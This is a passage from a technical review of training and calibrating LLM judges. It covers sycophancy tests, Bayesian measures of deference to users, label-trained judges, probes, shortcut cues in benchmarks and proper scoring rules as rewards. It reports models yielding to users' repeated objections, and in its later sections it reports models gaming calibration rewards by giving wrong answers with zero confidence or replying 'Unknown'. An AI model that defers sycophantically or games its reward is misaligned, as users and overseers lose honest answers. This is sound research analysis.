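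A challenge from someone who would object to any verdict gives no information about whether the verdict is right. The scripted challenges in these experiments were of that kind, but the judges could not have known this. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that an update should be assessed by the evidence available at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer. By that standard, a judge may be reasonable to yield to a credible expert who turns out to be fictional. Changing a verdict after someone repeats the same sentence ten times is harder to defend, because the repetitions add almost no evidence.

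Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, told models how accurate an adviser was and compared their responses with this ideal. The models gave opposing advice too much weight but also favored their own earlier answers. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden. This makes Kim and Khashabi's result more striking, because their follow-up version showed the models their own answers and most of them still gave way more often.

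### Separating evidence from assertion

Usually nobody knows how reliable the user is. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, deal with this by using the model's own probabilities as the standard. They ask the model how likely a claim X is, how likely some evidence E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to X after seeing E:

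$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,\bigl(1-P(X)\bigr)}.$$

They compare this figure with the probability the model states in three conditions: with the evidence alone, with a named third party who believes X, and with a user who believes X. The third party is a control, because anyone's opinion might be evidence.

The bookstore problem shows how this would work for a judge, with invented numbers. Before seeing any evidence, the judge assigns a 30% probability to $295 being right. The evidence is that a second solver, working alone, also got $295. The judge puts the probability of this at 80% if $295 is right and 20% if it is wrong. The consistent probability that $295 is right is then (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%.

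| Prompt | Stated probability | Log-odds | Distance from 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 60% | 0.41 | 3 points below |
| Evidence, and Maria believes $295 is right | 66% | 0.66 | 3 points above |
| Evidence, and the user believes $295 is right | 80% | 1.39 | 17 points above |

The move from 30% to 60% is an update on evidence, and its size is almost exactly right. Maria's opinion adds 0.26 to the log-odds, and the same opinion from the user adds another 0.72. BASIL counts that 0.72 as sycophancy. The right total is still $280. The measure covers only how the judge handles evidence, so a judge can be consistent and still reach the wrong verdict.

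If Bayes' rule alone produced these shifts, the judge would be treating Maria as right 56% of the time and the user as right 73% of the time. Giving the user's view more weight could be rational if the user is better informed. Users sometimes are, so the control makes sycophancy a likely explanation but doesn't prove it.

Atwell and colleagues tested six models, mostly small, on forecasting how conversations would end and on moral and cultural judgments. All six moved further toward the user's opinion than toward a third party's. The extra shift was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.08 for GPT-4o mini, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 52%. For Llama 3.2 1B it was 1.16, enough to move 50% to 76%. Most of GPT-4o mini's movement did not depend on the opinion being the user's, since a third party's opinion shifted it by 0.32.

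The paper also reports that a user's opinion increases a model's error when the model has already updated too far. This result is guaranteed, because the comparison includes only cases in which the opinion pushed the probability still higher. Across all cases, the results were mixed. When the team asked for each probability once, the error rose significantly only for the two smallest Llama models.

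A judge that rarely changes its verdict may be ignoring evidence. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also missed many corrections.

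Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found that training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it worse at accepting valid corrections. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers when a user objected without evidence. On one fact-checking dataset, the rate at which it gave up right answers fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers after seeing a reference note with the right one also fell, by about 50 points. Before this training, all four models in the study had made less use of a note when the user presented it as a personal belief, which is the opposite of deference.

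A better test would vary the challenger's reliability and keep the wording of the challenge the same. *Resist and Update* (2026) does this with artificial problems in which the correct probability is known. The same disagreement comes either from a witness with a stated record of accuracy or from one who answers at random. A judge that weighs testimony properly would move toward the reliable witness by the amount Bayes' rule gives and ignore the random one.

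## Training judges on labels

Training on verdicts without reasons can remove a strong agreement bias. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a judge to answer multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judge could not read. In one setting, a single advocate, called a consultant, argued for one of two answers with quotes from the text. The consultant defended the right answer half the time, but GPT-4-Turbo, with no extra training as a judge, agreed with it 72% of the time.

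With half the answers right, the formula for the acceptance rate gives

$$0.72 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TNR}), \qquad \mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{TNR} = 2 \times 0.72 - 1 = 0.44.$$

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) was therefore 44 points higher than its true negative rate (TNR). Since the TPR can't exceed 100%, the TNR was at most 56%, so the judge endorsed at least 44% of the wrong answers. Arnesen and colleagues attribute this to the tendency to agree with users that many models acquire from RLHF. They did not test this explanation, and a judge that sees only one side's quotes could endorse wrong answers because the quotes are persuasive rather than because it tends to agree.

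### Retraining on human verdicts

The team fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debates and 760 consultancies that people had judged. Each label gave the person's verdict and a confidence between 50% and 100%, but no reasons. The judge was therefore trained to predict human verdicts rather than correct answers, and about 10% of those verdicts were wrong.

Before this training, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when asked for a probability. The retrained judge had learned to write a confidence figure, but the team got better calibrated results by instead using the probability of the token that named the winning side. On held-out transcripts, the retrained judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original, for both debates and single consultants.

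The retrained judge was then too strict with new consultants, which the team built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It sided with the first version of the consultant only 36% of the time. After the team trained the consultant to win the judge's approval, the rate rose to about 50%. Accuracy with a single consultant averaged 68% and showed no trend as the consultant improved. If it was 68% throughout, the two error rates follow:

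| Consultant | Judge agrees | TPR | TNR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training to persuade | 36% | 54% | 82% | 1.02 | +0.41 |
| After training to persuade | 50% | 68% | 68% | 0.94 | 0.00 |

So the final balance arose because the judge was strict and the consultant was more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the judge was strict because its training transcripts came from people and GPT-4-Turbo, which argue differently from a small Llama model. A judge trained on one group of writers can apply the wrong acceptance threshold to another.

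The consultant also seems to have learned arguments that worked on this judge in particular. Across versions of the consultant, the correlation between success with the trained judge and success with an untrained GPT-4o judge was only 0.51, compared with 0.98 for models trained to debate an opponent.

### Hearing both sides

The same retrained judge did better when it was given an argument for each answer. The figures below are averages over all versions of the advocates.

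| What the judge hears | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate prompts, with the results averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, in one prompt | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Averaging a judge's probabilities for an answer across both consultants cancels a constant bias toward whoever is speaking. Suppose a judge gives answer A an 80% chance after hearing A's consultant, and gives answer B a 60% chance after hearing B's. The judge has endorsed both answers, but the second verdict gives A only a 40% chance. The average for A is (80% + 40%)/2, or 60%, so the judge picks A. Adding ten percentage points to both the 80% and the 60% would leave that average unchanged.

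Putting both cases in one prompt lets the judge compare the evidence directly. The replies added little, since debates without them produced equally accurate verdicts. But comparison changes the task, because the judge no longer has to decide whether a single answer is good enough. A developer who wants to know if $295 is right may have no rival answer to compare it with.

### Four ways to train on labels

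Developers have at least four ways to use labels to train a judge that grades single answers. The methods differ in which part of the judge's output is scored in training, where the probability comes from, and how much explanation the judge still gives.

| Method | What training scores | Probability | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict token | Probability of the correct verdict word | Share of "yes" among the "yes" and "no" tokens | None before the verdict |
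| Classification head | Output of a small layer added to the model | That output, between 0 and 1 | None |
| Small encoder | Output of a much smaller model built to classify text | That output, between 0 and 1 | None |
| Probe | A separate estimate of whether the judge's verdict is right | The probe's output | The judge's usual rationale, which doesn't explain the probability |

The verdict-token loss is −log p(v | x), the last term of the usual training loss without the rationale. A model can spell a verdict in several ways, such as "Yes" and "YES", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each one. If the total is Q₊ for acceptance and Q₋ for rejection, the judge's probability that the answer is right is

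$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{Q_+}{Q_+ + Q_-}.$$

Sampling a single yes or no discards most of the information in the judge's probability of "yes," because probabilities of 51% and 99% can both produce a "yes."

Reading the probability can fail in practice because some commercial interfaces report only the 20 most likely tokens, which may not include the losing verdict. When Xu asked a judge to reply with one letter, the next most likely tokens were punctuation and fragments of words. The other verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, or less than one in ten billion. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), judges whose probabilities are read this way are generally badly overconfident, so the readout needs training as well as a formula.

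A classification head replaces the verdict word with a number. Let s be the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The head computes p = σ(w·s + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts w and b to minimize the binary cross-entropy

$$-\bigl[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\bigr],$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is closer to the verdict-token method than it looks. A language model scores each token by multiplying s by a vector for that token, so with one token per verdict,

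$$p(\text{YES}) = \sigma\bigl((u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})\cdot s\bigr).$$

The verdict-token method is therefore a classification head whose starting weights are the model's existing output weights for the words "yes" and "no." A new head has to be trained from scratch, but it doesn't depend on which words represent the verdicts.

A small encoder is trained with the same cross-entropy loss. It cannot generate text, and it relates each token to the tokens on both sides, not only to earlier ones as a language model does.

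Cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities when averaged over the whole population of answers, but a judge trains on a limited sample and can become overconfident. Zhu and colleagues' models became overconfident on math after training on answers alone. Label training stops the rationale's wording from competing with the verdict during training, but it doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are calibrated.

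A probe leaves the judge as it is. The judge writes its rationale and verdict, and a small linear model reads the judge's internal state and estimates the chance ĉ that the verdict is right. Training minimizes the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{c}_i - a_i)^2,$$

where a is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. For a judge of single answers, ĉ also gives the chance that the answer is right, which is ĉ after an acceptance and 1 − ĉ after a rejection. If a judge accepts $295 and the probe gives that verdict a 20% chance of being right, the developer can overrule the judge.

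### Heads against label words

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, compared a classification head with instruction tuning for sorting patents into categories, which is a different task from judging answers. The instruction-tuned models wrote only the label, and the loss covered only the label's tokens, so the study compares two ways of training on labels and doesn't test the effect of training on rationales.

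The two methods were about equally accurate. On the set with five categories, the best head in the main comparison had an F1 score of 0.860 and the best instruction-tuned model had 0.853. Paired tests found no significant difference on that set (p = 0.24) or on a public set of patents that can each have several of 14 labels (p = 0.51). The head needed 12 million trainable parameters, compared with 168 million for the instruction-tuned model.

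The format of the label mattered much more for instruction tuning. With the same model and data, F1 on the five-category set was 0.753 when the model answered with letters, 0.785 with full names and 0.850 with a structured list. On the public set, the scores were 0.262, 0.277 and 0.838. The first two were low largely because the scoring program couldn't parse many of the letters and names. A head's output doesn't need parsing, but its training was less reliable. One of four runs of the leading head failed on the five-category set and three of four failed on the public set. The averages exclude those runs.

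The head's expected calibration error was 0.094 on the five-category set. It was 0.017 on the public set, but most labels there don't apply to most patents, so a model can get a low error by giving every label a low probability. Yousefiramandi and Cooney did not measure the calibration of the instruction-tuned models, so they did not test the claim that heads are better calibrated.

### A small encoder as judge

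In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder with 210 million parameters to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. They collected about a million answers from 36 models and had a larger language model, Nemotron-Super, label each one right or wrong. Human annotators agreed with its labels 97.5% of the time. Training took about 20 GPU-hours, and the judge takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor.

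The team also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the same labels with the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge classified correctly. None of the judges wrote reasoning before the verdict.

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B, untuned | Qwen3-0.6B, tuned | Qwen3-14B, untuned | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.2 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
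| SQuAD 2 (reading) | 62.7 | 84.9 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| MATH | 58.7 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| GPQA (hard science), not in training | 65.9 | 82.0 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| DROP (reading), not in training | 69.3 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.2 |

Training on labels raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model from chance to 94.3% on MMLU. The encoder outperformed the tuned language model on all seven tasks used to train them, but on only five of the eight new tasks, so part of its advantage was specific to the training tasks.

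JudgeLM, trained on GPT-4's scores and reasons, did poorly. Its 7-billion-parameter version correctly judged 80.0% of answers to AIME 2024, a hard math competition, but only 26.7% of answers to the grade-school problems in GSM8K. A judge that rejected nearly everything would produce this pattern, because most models fail AIME problems and solve grade-school ones. This result does not show the leniency that the hypothesis predicts, although the test format again differed from the pairs JudgeLM was trained on.

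These results are weak evidence of how well a judge works without an answer key, because a judge that sees the reference answer of $280 can reject $295 without adding anything up. The study also reports accuracy but not the two error rates or the calibration of the encoder's output. Nemotron's labels were treated as correct in both training and testing, so if Nemotron wrongly accepts certain answers, the encoder can learn to accept them too without lowering its measured accuracy.

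### Probes on a judge's internal state

Probes come closest to providing a calibrated judge that still explains its verdicts. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 4,000 comparisons with known outcomes. The judges, told to mention any doubts, reasoned first and then picked the better of two responses. The team compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed. The table gives the expected calibration error for three of the eight judges. PPE Correctness is the kind of data the probes had trained on, and the other two sets were new to them.

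| Judge | Test set | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | PPE Correctness | 0.108 | 0.145 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.276 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
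| J1 Llama 8B | PPE Correctness | 0.213 | 0.260 | 0.069 |
| J1 Llama 8B | JudgeBench | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| J1 Llama 8B | RewardBench | 0.007 | 0.078 | 0.190 |

The probe was much better on the first two sets and worse on RewardBench, which is easier. J1 Llama 8B, which had further training as a judge, was right 54.9% of the time on JudgeBench and 84.4% on RewardBench. If it was overconfident throughout JudgeBench, its average stated confidence there was about 81%, nearly the same as on RewardBench. It seems to have stated a little over 80% whatever the difficulty, which was close to its actual accuracy on RewardBench. The probe had learned from harder comparisons, so its confidence was too low when the judge did well.

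Sampling ten verdicts had given good calibration in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but here it made the Llama judges overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident. It also took about ten times as much compute as a probe.

The probes were well calibrated, but they were only slightly better, if at all, than stated confidence at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a right verdict gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing scores 50%. On JudgeBench, the probe scored 52% for Llama 8B, 58% for Llama 70B and 71% for Qwen 32B, compared with 47%, 58% and 69% for stated confidence. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from lowering confidence overall. For Llama 8B, the probe gave verdicts a confidence of about 50%, and about half of them were right.

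The probe recovered some information that the output probabilities had lost. For Qwen 32B, a confidence score based on the model's own token probabilities had an AUROC of 51%, compared with 71% for the probe. This fits Xu's finding that the probability of a judge's verdict token doesn't reflect uncertainty once the rationale has determined the verdict. The model's internal state evidently still contains some of that uncertainty.

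Radharapu and colleagues also found that training with the Brier score gave better calibration than cross-entropy on most test sets, although cross-entropy did better on RewardBench. For Llama 70B on PPE Correctness, the calibration error was 0.037 with the Brier score and 0.150 with cross-entropy. Both losses in principle favor accurate probabilities, so the difference may depend on details such as how the team used the probe's output. They clipped it to between 0 and 1 and treated it directly as a probability, which suits the Brier score's squared error better than cross-entropy.

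### Learning the wrong signal

The main objection to training judges on labels is that a judge can learn any feature that predicts the label. Unlike a rationale, which has to at least mention an error, a label doesn't show why an answer is wrong.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a severe flaw in a benchmark for judges. The judges read a log of an AI agent's actions in a text game and had to name the step where it went wrong. The benchmark's developers had created each failure by inserting an error at one step and then letting the agent continue. In 310 of 311 logs, that step was the last to include the agent's written reasoning, and later steps recorded only actions and observations. A program could therefore find almost every error by picking the last step with any reasoning.

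Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models with a loss on the answer tokens only, and tested them on tasks left out of training. They then had another model write plausible reasoning for the steps after each error, leaving the error unchanged. The table shows the percentage of errors each judge located, with two training runs for each tuned model.

| Judge | Original logs | Reasoning added after the error |
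|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untuned | 57.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 99.7, 99.7 | 64.0, 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untuned | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned | 100.0, 99.7 | 2.3, 0.6 |

On the original logs, the tuned judges were indistinguishable from perfect ones, even on new tasks, because those tasks contained the same cue. The added reasoning lowered the tuned judges' scores by 31 to 99 points and those of the untuned judges listed here by at most 9. In a control, repeating one generic sentence at every step after the error lowered the tuned judges' scores by 1 to 59 points. Repeating it at every step before the error did not lower the scores of the two tuned models that Xu and Gao tested this way.

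When the last step with reasoning moved to the end of the log, at most 8.4% of the tuned judges' answers moved there too. The judges had therefore not simply learned to pick that step. A test that only checked whether answers follow the cue would have missed the loss of accuracy, so Xu and Gao recommend measuring that as well.

The larger model, Qwen3-8B, was 64% to 69% accurate on the altered logs after tuning, still better than GPT-4.1 or its own untuned version. It may have learned to recognize errors, or it may have relied on a different cue. Such cues could remain, because a simple word-counting classifier still found 91% of the errors in those logs, even though it read each step in isolation and so could not check one step against another.

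Probes can have the same weakness. On another benchmark in the study, a linear probe on Qwen3-8B's internal states located 77.8% of inserted errors but only 30.9% of errors that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the agents' own. The origin of the errors may explain only part of the probe's 47-point gap, because the two groups also covered different subjects. Among agent tasks alone, the gap was 8.5 points and statistically uncertain.

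These experiments did not include a judge trained on rationales for comparison. Such a judge might have had to learn why a step was wrong, or it might have found the step by the same cue and then written a justification. The experiments also covered only one collection of logs and two model sizes. Still, many training sets for judges contain deliberately inserted errors, and those sets are the most likely to contain such a cue.

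The proportion of acceptances can also act as a cue. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested this with worked examples in a judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted about 82% of answers on each of two question sets, 27 and 16 percentage points more than with examples that didn't lean toward acceptance. Examples that were mostly rejections produced no matching drop. The study did no training, but it is a reason to check whether training labels lean toward acceptance or rejection.

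A possible remedy is to vary the cue while keeping the label fixed, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues build training data this way, adding known distractions such as extra length to responses whose quality they have already established. For the game logs, this would mean continuing the reasoning past the error in a large share of the training examples. The developer has to know about the cue first, and the cue in the game logs was unplanned.

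### How tuned judges age

A judge also becomes outdated as the models it assesses improve. Singh and colleagues trained three judges on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style math problems. They then tested the judges on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. The judges learned from a teacher's rationales, so the results concern fine-tuned judges in general, not just label training.

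All nine combinations of judge and training method were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Better models may make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to catch, but that can't explain the whole drop, because eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers were less accurate on the older ones. Judges seem to adapt to the kind of answer they train on, as Arnesen and colleagues' judge apparently adapted to its consultants.

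Retraining from scratch on the newer answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. With DPO, continuing to train the old judge on newer answers takes less compute and did about as well as retraining for two of the three judges. For Llama 3.1 8B, it achieved a little over half of the gain from retraining.

New questions reduced accuracy more than new models did. The team compared fresh answers to questions from the training set with fresh answers to questions the judge had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. One likely reason is that a judge learns the answers to its training questions and then recognizes them, which doesn't help with new questions. The largest of the three judges, with 24 billion parameters, had the biggest drops in most of these comparisons.

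Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that their judge, an encoder, lost much less accuracy on new models. When they left a family of models out of its training data, its accuracy on that family's answers usually fell by less than a point. The encoder always had a reference answer, so it did not have to solve the problem or recognize a new model's typical mistakes.

Singh and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, but calibration can also worsen over time. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* argues that a judge that supplies rewards should stay calibrated as the model being trained changes. *VERA* (2026) proposes regularly updating the judge by training it on each new batch of verified verdicts and a selection of earlier ones. A probe may also need retraining whenever its judge is updated, since the internal states it reads can change.

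## Rewarding judges with proper scoring rules

Most ways of training a judge on labels either drop the rationale or get the probability from a separate probe. Reinforcement learning lets a judge write a rationale, then give a verdict and a probability in ordinary text, such as "reject, 30% chance that the answer is right." A program extracts the verdict and the number and computes a reward by comparing them with the known label, so the wording of the rationale has no direct effect on the reward.

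Training still changes the rationale, because it makes every token of a high-scoring output more likely. But a rationale can raise the reward only by leading to a better verdict or number. In the earlier example, a judge that was 70% sure an answer was wrong but couldn't find the error scored higher by endorsing the answer. If the reward depends only on the number, the judge does best to report a 30% chance that the answer is right, however vague its rationale.

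Having the judge write out its probability also avoids a problem that Xu found with verdict tokens. Once the rationale has determined the verdict, the verdict token's probability no longer reflects the judge's uncertainty. A written probability such as "30%" records that uncertainty in the text, even under greedy decoding.

### Why the squared error works and a linear reward fails

Suppose that answers of a certain kind are right with probability p, and the judge states q. The Brier score is a penalty of (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The average penalty is

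$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p. The judge therefore does best by stating the true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

A simpler reward might pay the judge q if the answer is right and 1 − q if it is wrong. On average, that comes to

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)q.$$

If a judge believes there is a 70% chance that an answer is correct and is rewarded with the probability it gave to the actual outcome, its average reward for stating probability q is 0.3 + 0.4q. Stating 70% earns 0.58 and stating 100% earns 0.70, so training would push a 70% belief to certainty. Under the Brier score, stating 70% is better because its average penalty is 0.21, compared with 0.30 for stating 100%.

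The logarithmic score, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper. Its penalty has no upper limit, so a single wrong answer given with nearly 100% confidence can outweigh many good forecasts. Developers usually clip q to keep it away from 0% and 100%.

The Brier score also penalizes a judge whose stated probability varies by chance from one rationale to the next. This variation raises the average penalty by the variance of the stated probability. Suppose a kind of answer is right 60% of the time. A judge that always states 60% has an average penalty of 0.24. A judge that states 90% after half its rationales and 30% after the other half also averages 60%, but its average penalty is 0.33.

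### Training judges to match many votes

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to this design. Its judges read two responses, A and B, and stated the probability that B was better. They learned to predict the share of annotators who would prefer B, not whether B was correct, so the ideal output for an evenly divided pair was 50%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash cast every vote in place of human annotators. It used one of seven personas each time, such as a safety advocate, someone who favors concise answers or an everyday user. The questions and responses came from the JudgeLM collection.

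The team trained Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning, using 50,000 votes for each method. For supervised learning, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and trained the judge to predict the share of votes for B. One version learned to write only the number. Another learned to write a rationale first, imitating rationales that Gemini had written after seeing the share. For reinforcement learning, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and used the Brier or logarithmic score as the reward. One yes-or-no vote per pair is enough because the judge gets its best average score by reporting the true share.

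The table compares these judges with the untrained models and with temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's verdict probabilities using one constant fitted to labeled data. The test set had 1,000 questions with ten votes each. In each cell, the first figure is for Gemma and the second for Qwen.

| Method | Squared error from vote share | Agrees with majority | ECE | Same choice after swapping A and B |
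|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning first | 0.107 / 0.157 | 78.9% / 72.4% | 0.087 / 0.169 | 80.9% / 64.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 / 0.117 | 80.7% / 74.0% | 0.083 / 0.153 | 79.6% / 64.9% |
| Supervised, number only | 0.097 / 0.114 | 83.1% / 82.6% | 0.097 / 0.134 | 83.8% / 82.8% |
| Supervised, rationale and number | 0.103 / 0.103 | 82.1% / 81.2% | 0.111 / 0.110 | 78.0% / 83.4% |
| Reinforcement, Brier | 0.076 / 0.089 | 87.1% / 85.8% | 0.088 / 0.102 | 89.3% / 90.1% |
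| Reinforcement, logarithmic | 0.093 / 0.119 | 85.5% / 82.4% | 0.114 / 0.147 | 87.8% / 87.3% |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward gave the best results on every measure except Gemma's ECE, where temperature scaling did slightly better. The paper reports that this training cut squared error by 18% to 51% and ECE by 4% to 45%, and raised consistency after a swap by 7% to 81%. The largest figures compare the trained Qwen judge with an untrained one that didn't reason first and kept its choice only 49.6% of the time.

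Even the best judge was often far from the vote share. Its squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the true share, but this noise adds at most 0.025 to the squared error.

The ECE column is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues computed it against the majority vote. Suppose seven out of ten annotators prefer B on every pair and the judge gives B a 70% probability each time, which is exactly what it was trained to do. The majority label is always B, so the judge is scored as 100% accurate at 70% confidence, and its ECE is 0.30. The squared error from the vote share is the better measure here.

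The advantage of reinforcement learning comes partly from the scoring rule and partly from the data, since the judges trained this way saw ten times as many different pairs. Training Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each improved on the untrained model but did worse than training on 50,000 pairs. For a fixed labelling budget, collecting one vote per pair on more pairs seems to work better than collecting many votes on fewer pairs.

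The two supervised versions allow a rare comparison of a judge trained on rationales with one trained on the number alone. Adding the rationale made Gemma worse on all four measures. It made Qwen better on three and worse at agreeing with the majority, so the results don't show that rationales harm judges in general.

The judges also did well on about 1,000 pairs that people had judged. Gemma with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority on 73.2% of them, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4 and 65.1% for JudgeLM. But its F1 score, averaged equally over "A," "B" and "tie," was only slightly higher than GPT-4's (0.622 against 0.618). Qwen's was lower, at 0.556. The trained judges may have raised their agreement rate partly by seldom calling a tie.

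On JudgeBench, whose questions have verifiable answers, the same Gemma judge scored 46.6%, slightly above Gemini 1.5 Pro. Li and colleagues conclude that learning to predict preferences didn't harm performance on objective questions. They don't report Gemma's score before this training, so the result can't show whether the training harmed performance.

### Adding a reward for being right

A score for confidence alone has a loophole if the model also chooses the answer. It can give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole with a method called RLCR. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

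$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

The proof takes one more line than the proof for the Brier score. If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to report is q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.49 on average, while a deliberately wrong one gets 0.

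A judge that states only the probability that the presented answer is right doesn't need RLCR's correctness term, because the judge can't change the answer. The term matters if the judge gives a verdict and a separate confidence in that verdict. Suppose an answer is 90% likely to be wrong. "Reject, 90% confident" and "accept, 10% confident" have the same average Brier penalty of 0.09. Under RLCR, the average reward is 0.81 for the rejection and 0.01 for the acceptance.

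Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. On the standard test, a model rewarded only for correctness was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37. The model trained with RLCR was right 62.1% of the time, with an ECE of 0.03. On six other datasets, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.21, which is still high but much better than the other model's 0.46.

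The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without this analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the model rewarded only for correctness lowered its ECE slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement in calibration, though the analysis helped.

In a version trained on math, the model first imitated another model's analyses of uncertainty on 500 examples. On other subjects, this lowered its ECE from 0.25 to 0.18 but also lowered its accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because it had lost earlier skills.

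One of the team's checks would also suit judges. They collected several incompatible answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each. At most one can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on the kind of question used in training. On other datasets it went above 100%, but by less than it did for the model rewarded only for correctness. If a judge assesses $280, $295 and $315 separately as answers to the same question and gives each a 60% chance of being right, its confidence adds up to 180%. The developer can see that this is too high without knowing the correct answer.

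### Confidence in a fixed answer

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used a setup even closer to judging. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 first answered a trivia question. The team then held that answer fixed and trained the model to state its confidence in it from 0 to 10, with the logarithmic score as the reward. This has the same form as judging a presented answer, except that the model assesses its own answer and writes no rationale.

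The ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The model also became much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and its AUROC rose from 59% to 86%. A trained probe had a slightly lower ECE of 0.019 but also a lower AUROC of 82%.

The model got better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones on two new sets of questions, but its calibration improved on only one. On medical questions, the ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and the AUROC rose from 51% to 66%. On commonsense questions, the AUROC rose from 54% to 64%, but the ECE barely changed, going from 0.282 to 0.293.

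### How large the calibration reward can be

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B to answer questions and state its confidence. When the reward was the Brier or logarithmic score alone, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets. On easy math problems, for example, accuracy was 95.4% with a reward for correctness and 0.03% with the Brier score alone. Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with zero confidence.

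The reward for correctness also has to be large enough. With a weight k on the Brier penalty, an honest model's average reward is

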